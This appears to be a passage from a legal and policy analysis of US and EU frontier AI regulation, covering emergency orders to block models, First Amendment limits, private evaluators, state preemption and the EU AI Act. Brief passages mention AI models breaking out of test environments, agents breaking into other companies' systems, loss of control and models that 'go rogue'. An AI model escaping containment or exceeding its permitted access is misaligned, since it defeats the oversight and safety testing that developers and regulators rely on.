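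Procedural duties are a better substitute for independence from the president. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, so a law could require an AI regulator to publish its reasons, disclose its evidence where security allows, and answer an evaluator's warning by a deadline. The president could still replace the head of the agency, but the successor would have the same duties.

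Thomas would protect the proposed industry body from politics by letting only its board remove board members. Berry (2026) argues in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that directors of a private entity with government power need the same kind of appointment as federal officers. If courts accepted this, the president might gain a say in who sits on the board. The delegation cases already require the board to be subordinate to an agency that the president controls. A private board could slow political interference and make it more visible, but the agency would make the final decisions.

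### When blocking a model restricts speech

A developer could also claim that its model or the weights it wants to publish are speech that the First Amendment protects. The best precedents concern source code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that the government can regulate what code does.

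Weights are less obviously speech than source code is. Programmers can read source code and use it to exchange ideas, but nobody can read hundreds of billions of numbers that way. Researchers do publish weights to share their work, though. A model's answers are closer to ordinary speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

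Even if releasing a model is speech, the government can restrict it for some reasons unrelated to the ideas expressed. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied to a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. It unanimously upheld the law because of concerns about a foreign government collecting Americans' data. The government could make a similar argument for an order against a model that breaks into computer networks. An order against a model that explains how to make a pathogen would be harder to defend, because the danger lies in what the model tells people.

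If a court treated the regulator as a licensor of speech, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) would become important. Ronald Freedman showed a film at a Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction and required three safeguards:

- The censor must go to court and carry the burden of proving that the film is unprotected.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation.
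- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

A provisional remedy fits these requirements well if the agency has to prove its case and the judge decides quickly. An open-ended licensing system that left it to the developer to sue would not fit them, and neither would the June order, which applied "until further notice".

The *Freedman* safeguards may not apply to AI. In a 2002 case about permits for events in Chicago's parks, the Court held that a licensing system did not need them if officials were not judging the content of speech. To claim them, a developer would therefore have to show both that releasing its model was speech and that the agency was judging its content. Since nobody knows how courts would rule on either point, choosing a provisional remedy would give Congress some protection against an adverse ruling, with little downside.

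Compulsory reports raise a different free speech problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A requirement to report test results and incidents is easier to defend than a requirement to publish an opinion on catastrophic risk, because those reports are mostly factual.

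### The legal risk of four design choices

| Design choice | What is settled | What is still disputed | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fines | An agency cannot impose a binding fine for fraud without a jury, but can propose one that a jury then considers afresh | Whether an agency can impose binding fines for missing or late reports | High for binding fines, low for the FCC procedure |
| Release bans | An agency can act first in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows | Whether models or weights are speech | Low to moderate under a clear new law with fast court review, high under an old law |
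| Private evaluators | They can test and advise if government decides | How much a private body can enforce before government reviews its action | Low for published opinions, high for a private veto |
| Independent board | The president can dismiss leaders who exercise executive power | Whether Congress can protect the heads of a testing-only body, and how directors of a private regulator must be appointed | High for a regulator, uncertain for a testing-only body |

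## How current bills and laws divide the powers

The three main AI bills in Congress in early December 2026 would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the federal government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). They are the revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat; the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy. The bills differ mainly on who tests the models and whether a developer needs permission to release one.

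### Three versions of one bill

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released in June. The draft would have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, a permanent legal basis. A summary from Trahan's office describes CAISI's job as developing voluntary guidelines and standards. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

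On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It had three sponsors from each party. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this came only seven weeks after the discussion draft, which is fast for Congress.

Trahan released another version in November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that this version made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed and added a catastrophic risk category for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of it, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

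| Proposal | Who tests | Federal safety standards | Approval before release | Who can block a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | Licensed private evaluators | Minimum contents for developers' own safety frameworks | No | Commerce Secretary | Displaced in three areas |
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent private evaluators | None binding | No | Federal government | Kept |
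| MONITOR | Independent private evaluators | Set through licensing | Yes | Federal government | Kept |
| SAFE | Government staff inside the companies | Binding | No, but models must meet the standards | Commerce Secretary | Kept |
| Anthropic's October draft | Registered private evaluators | None | No | Federal court | Displaced, though Anthropic has promised changes |

### How the July FRONTIER text would block a model

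The July text gives the Commerce Secretary a two-stage emergency power. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order after preliminarily determining that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order can cover the whole model or only certain uses or users, and it can stop development and internal use as well as sales. The Secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait.

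The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold one and decide. The department must show the developer all the information it relied on, and it has the burden of proving that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue a second one on the same facts. To keep the model blocked, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs new findings.

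A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. This test gives the department far more discretion than the October draft, which calls for review "without deference". No court can review a provisional order before a final one exists, unless the developer claims the law itself is unconstitutional.

This delay is the weakest part of the procedure. If a developer requests a hearing on the first day, the Secretary could take until day 31 to decide and until day 38 to issue a final order. Anthropic's models were back on the market 19 days after the June letter, so a provisional order of that length would have ended without any judge reviewing it. The Secretary would also choose the official who runs the hearing. If a court later decided that releasing a model is speech, the arrangement would fit badly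 with the prompt court review that *Freedman v. Maryland* requires. Congress could fix this easily by letting the developer go to court on the first day while the order stays in force.

In other respects, the text addresses the June events better than Anthropic's draft does. It would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The October draft restrains federal departments other than Commerce, but Commerce itself administers export controls. The July wording still leaves a gap, because an administration could restrict a model and give a different reason, such as preventing its use by Chinese military intelligence, which the June letter had cited. The developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

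A developer that violates an emergency order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day. That is less than a fifth of what Anthropic spent each day on research and development in the first half of 2026, so a company might decide to pay rather than comply. Wilful violations also carry a criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison, which would probably worry executives more. The government would also find it easier to get an injunction than under the traditional four-part test, because the text requires the judge to order compliance without proof of irreparable harm.

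### Gaps in the July text's ordinary rules

Most of the evidence for an emergency order would come from private evaluators, but the July text requires only "very large" developers to hire them. A developer qualifies if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The emergency power covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The government could therefore block a smaller company's model but might have no outside evaluation showing that it should. The regulator could raise these thresholds over time but not lower them, although dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

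Evaluators would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The text defines this as enough protection for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weighing benefits is reasonable in principle, but it is hard for a private evaluator to do. A biosecurity group may be able to estimate how much a model helps someone make a pathogen. But it has no special ability to estimate how many lives the model will save by speeding up medical research, and the developer will have an optimistic estimate to offer.

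If the evaluator finds the protection inadequate, it recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about them, and the evaluator then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. No section of the bill plainly requires the developer to carry out the corrections, although the regulator's rules could make some compulsory. Otherwise, the government can only use the emergency power, and a secretary might hesitate to declare an emergency because a company refused to improve a safeguard.

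The July text has better rules on incident reports than Anthropic's framework. It counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and it requires a report within 72 hours, while the framework allows 15 days. Under the July text, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify.

### Government testers, licences and limits on pace

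The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. These evaluators would not depend on developers for business, and their tests would cover models used internally to automate AI research, which rules on public release do not cover. The work would require far more staff than CAISI has. Ten evaluators at each of five developers, at $1 million per evaluator, would cost $50 million a year, more than three times CAISI's current budget.

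The bill would also let CAISI make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim, who considers SAFE the strongest of the three, thinks this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The provision also resembles the "speed limits" that Amodei proposed in November. A limit on capability growth would be hard to enforce, because METR's estimates of how fast models improve vary widely with the choice of benchmarks. CAISI could also set bounds on the inputs to development. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but a company that found a more efficient training method could still advance quickly within it.

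SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a developer's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, that company could seek compensation without basing its claim on older law. This would give developers a financial reason to isolate their agents even when no regulator was watching.

Schiff's MONITOR Act takes the FDA's approach. Private evaluators would examine advanced models, and a developer could not release one without approval. Hashim says this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. A public licensing law would at least give developers rules they could read, whereas the administration has kept its current framework secret. But it would also delay the release of every advanced model, and the burden would depend on how quickly the regulator had to decide and what happened if it missed the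 deadline.

Hashim mainly criticizes SAFE because most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the emergency power would begin almost immediately. The July FRONTIER text would be no faster. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the department would have until 30 June to write rules for licensing evaluators. If it licensed the first evaluator that day, the largest developers would have until 30 June 2028 to hire one, also 18 months after enactment. The first report might arrive at the end of 2028.

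Both bills could therefore let the government block models long before it regularly received evidence about them. Until then, a secretary would depend on CAISI, intelligence agencies, and whatever companies and their rivals chose to disclose, much as in June. Congress could shorten the gap by requiring developers to give CAISI access from the first day, using existing evaluators.

### What the state laws require

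California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of them is a licensing law.

California's SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit, which the other two do not.

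The main weakness of the state laws is their low maximum fines. IAPP's *A view from DC* contrasts the June federal draft, which allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, with state laws that cap the total at $1 million to $3 million. A developer that failed to publish its framework for 90 days could owe up to $90 million under the federal draft, but could treat the fine under state law as a minor expense.

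### Floors and ceilings

Lawyers call it preemption when federal law displaces state law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

Developers prefer a ceiling because they sell the same model everywhere. Fifty states could demand 50 different audits, and the strictest state would in practice set the rule for the whole country. Compliance costs would fall hardest on smaller companies. Supporters of a floor argue that states have acted while Congress has not, and that a weak federal law with a ceiling could leave the public worse off than no federal law. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework so far but "net-negative as written"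 because it displaced so much state law.

The July text was narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. State attorneys general who opted in could also enforce many of the federal rules by suing developers. The Foundation for American Innovation presented this as an answer to the criticism of the June draft.

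The three areas are nevertheless the core of the state frontier laws. It is unclear whether existing laws would survive. The July text forbids states to "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that a law already in force is not new. A developer would reply that the ban on enforcement would mean little if it applied only to future laws. SB 53's whistleblower protections would be more likely to survive because they fall outside the three areas. Their survival matters because the July text contains no such protections of its own.

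The timing of the ban on state rules is a bigger problem than its scope. The ban has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year to publish the safety frameworks that federal law would require. If courts read the ban to cover existing laws, California would lose its power to enforce its framework rule a year before the federal one applied. Congress could avoid this by displacing each state rule only when the matching federal rule takes effect. The revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE avoid the problem by leaving stronger state laws in place.

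### The dispute over the October draft

Anthropic's October draft would have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, which was one of Nathan Calvin's objections to it. The July FRONTIER text makes its emergency procedure exclusive only for federal officials, so a state attorney general could still ask a court to act under a general law such as public nuisance.

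These decisions should arguably stay in one federal court, because otherwise a judge in one state could disrupt a product used across the country, and several judges could issue conflicting orders on the same evidence. But under the October draft only Commerce could bring a case, even if an administration was protecting a friendly company. A better compromise would keep the single federal court but let a state attorney general bring a case there when Commerce declined to.

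The draft's limits on legislatures are harder to defend, because they would displace state evaluation rules that Commerce could not replace. Hashim thought such a law could use up Congress's willingness to act and prevent stronger regulation later. Anthropic has promised narrower wording but has not published it, so it is unclear how much state power the company wants to preserve.

### Supporters, opponents and prospects

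The July FRONTIER text attracted support from groups that favour private evaluators. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, one such group, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that technology changes too fast for fixed rules. He wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The text supports that accountability by withdrawing an evaluator's licence if models it has cleared prove inadequately protected. But the text also shields evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which removes another reason to be careful.

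Jacobs presented SAFE as a response to companies that "write their own rules while their own models break out of test environments", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy praised the bill for letting Utah and other states set their own safeguards. Her support shows that a Republican can back federal rules that don't stop states from going further. Still, SAFE has only one Republican sponsor, while the version of FRONTIER that displaced state laws had three.

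OpenAI's June framework conflicts with all three December bills because it gave CAISI no veto and displaced state laws. OpenAI's leaders have since called for standards to keep people "in control of the future", but a company can support standards and still oppose a veto. David Sacks's objections to queues and to rules that reach ordinary start-ups apply most strongly to MONITOR, because developers would have to wait for a licence before every covered release.

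Other proposals may compete with these. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block models and a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described a reported bill by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar as a long way from a deal. It also reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee responsible for much of this field, supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue.

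Any of these bills that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will control the next Congress, which improves the prospects of bills that preserve state laws. Such bills would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and a strict state law like this could make developers more willing to accept a federal one.

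### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can already restrict a frontier model without first going to court. It enforces the EU's AI Act through its AI Office. Under the act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, but they do not need approval before release.

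The Commission's powers escalate in steps. It can first demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if a panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can then ask the developer to comply with the law, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making such a request, it can open talks with the developer and make any resulting commitments binding.

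The Commission can fine a developer that ignores one of these demands, which the law calls "requests". The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $60 billion in turnover, that is $1.8 billion. A penalty of $1 million a day for a single violation under the July FRONTIER text would take almost five years to reach that amount. A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, but a decision stays in effect during the challenge unless a court suspends it.

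The AI Act creates an agency-order system. The Commission can act on an ordinary breach of the rules, not only an imminent catastrophe, so it can order a developer to improve a weak safeguard without declaring an emergency. The July FRONTIER text lacks this middle option. But the AI Act does not give developers the fast, fixed timetable for a hearing that the July text does, and the steps before a withdrawal could take months.

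The EU also introduced its rules in an order that American legislators could copy. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, although models already on sale before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, and most leading developers used the interval to sign a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them. The disadvantage was that when OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident in May 2026, the Commission could not yet have fined the company, even if the law had clearly required a report.

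Europe's enforcement powers are only four months old, so it is too early to tell whether a regulator with this much discretion uses it well. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on both sides of the Atlantic around published safety frameworks. The two sides differ on what happens when a framework fails. The Commission could soon order an American developer to withdraw a model from Europe while an American court, or a Commerce Secretary, left it on sale in the United States.
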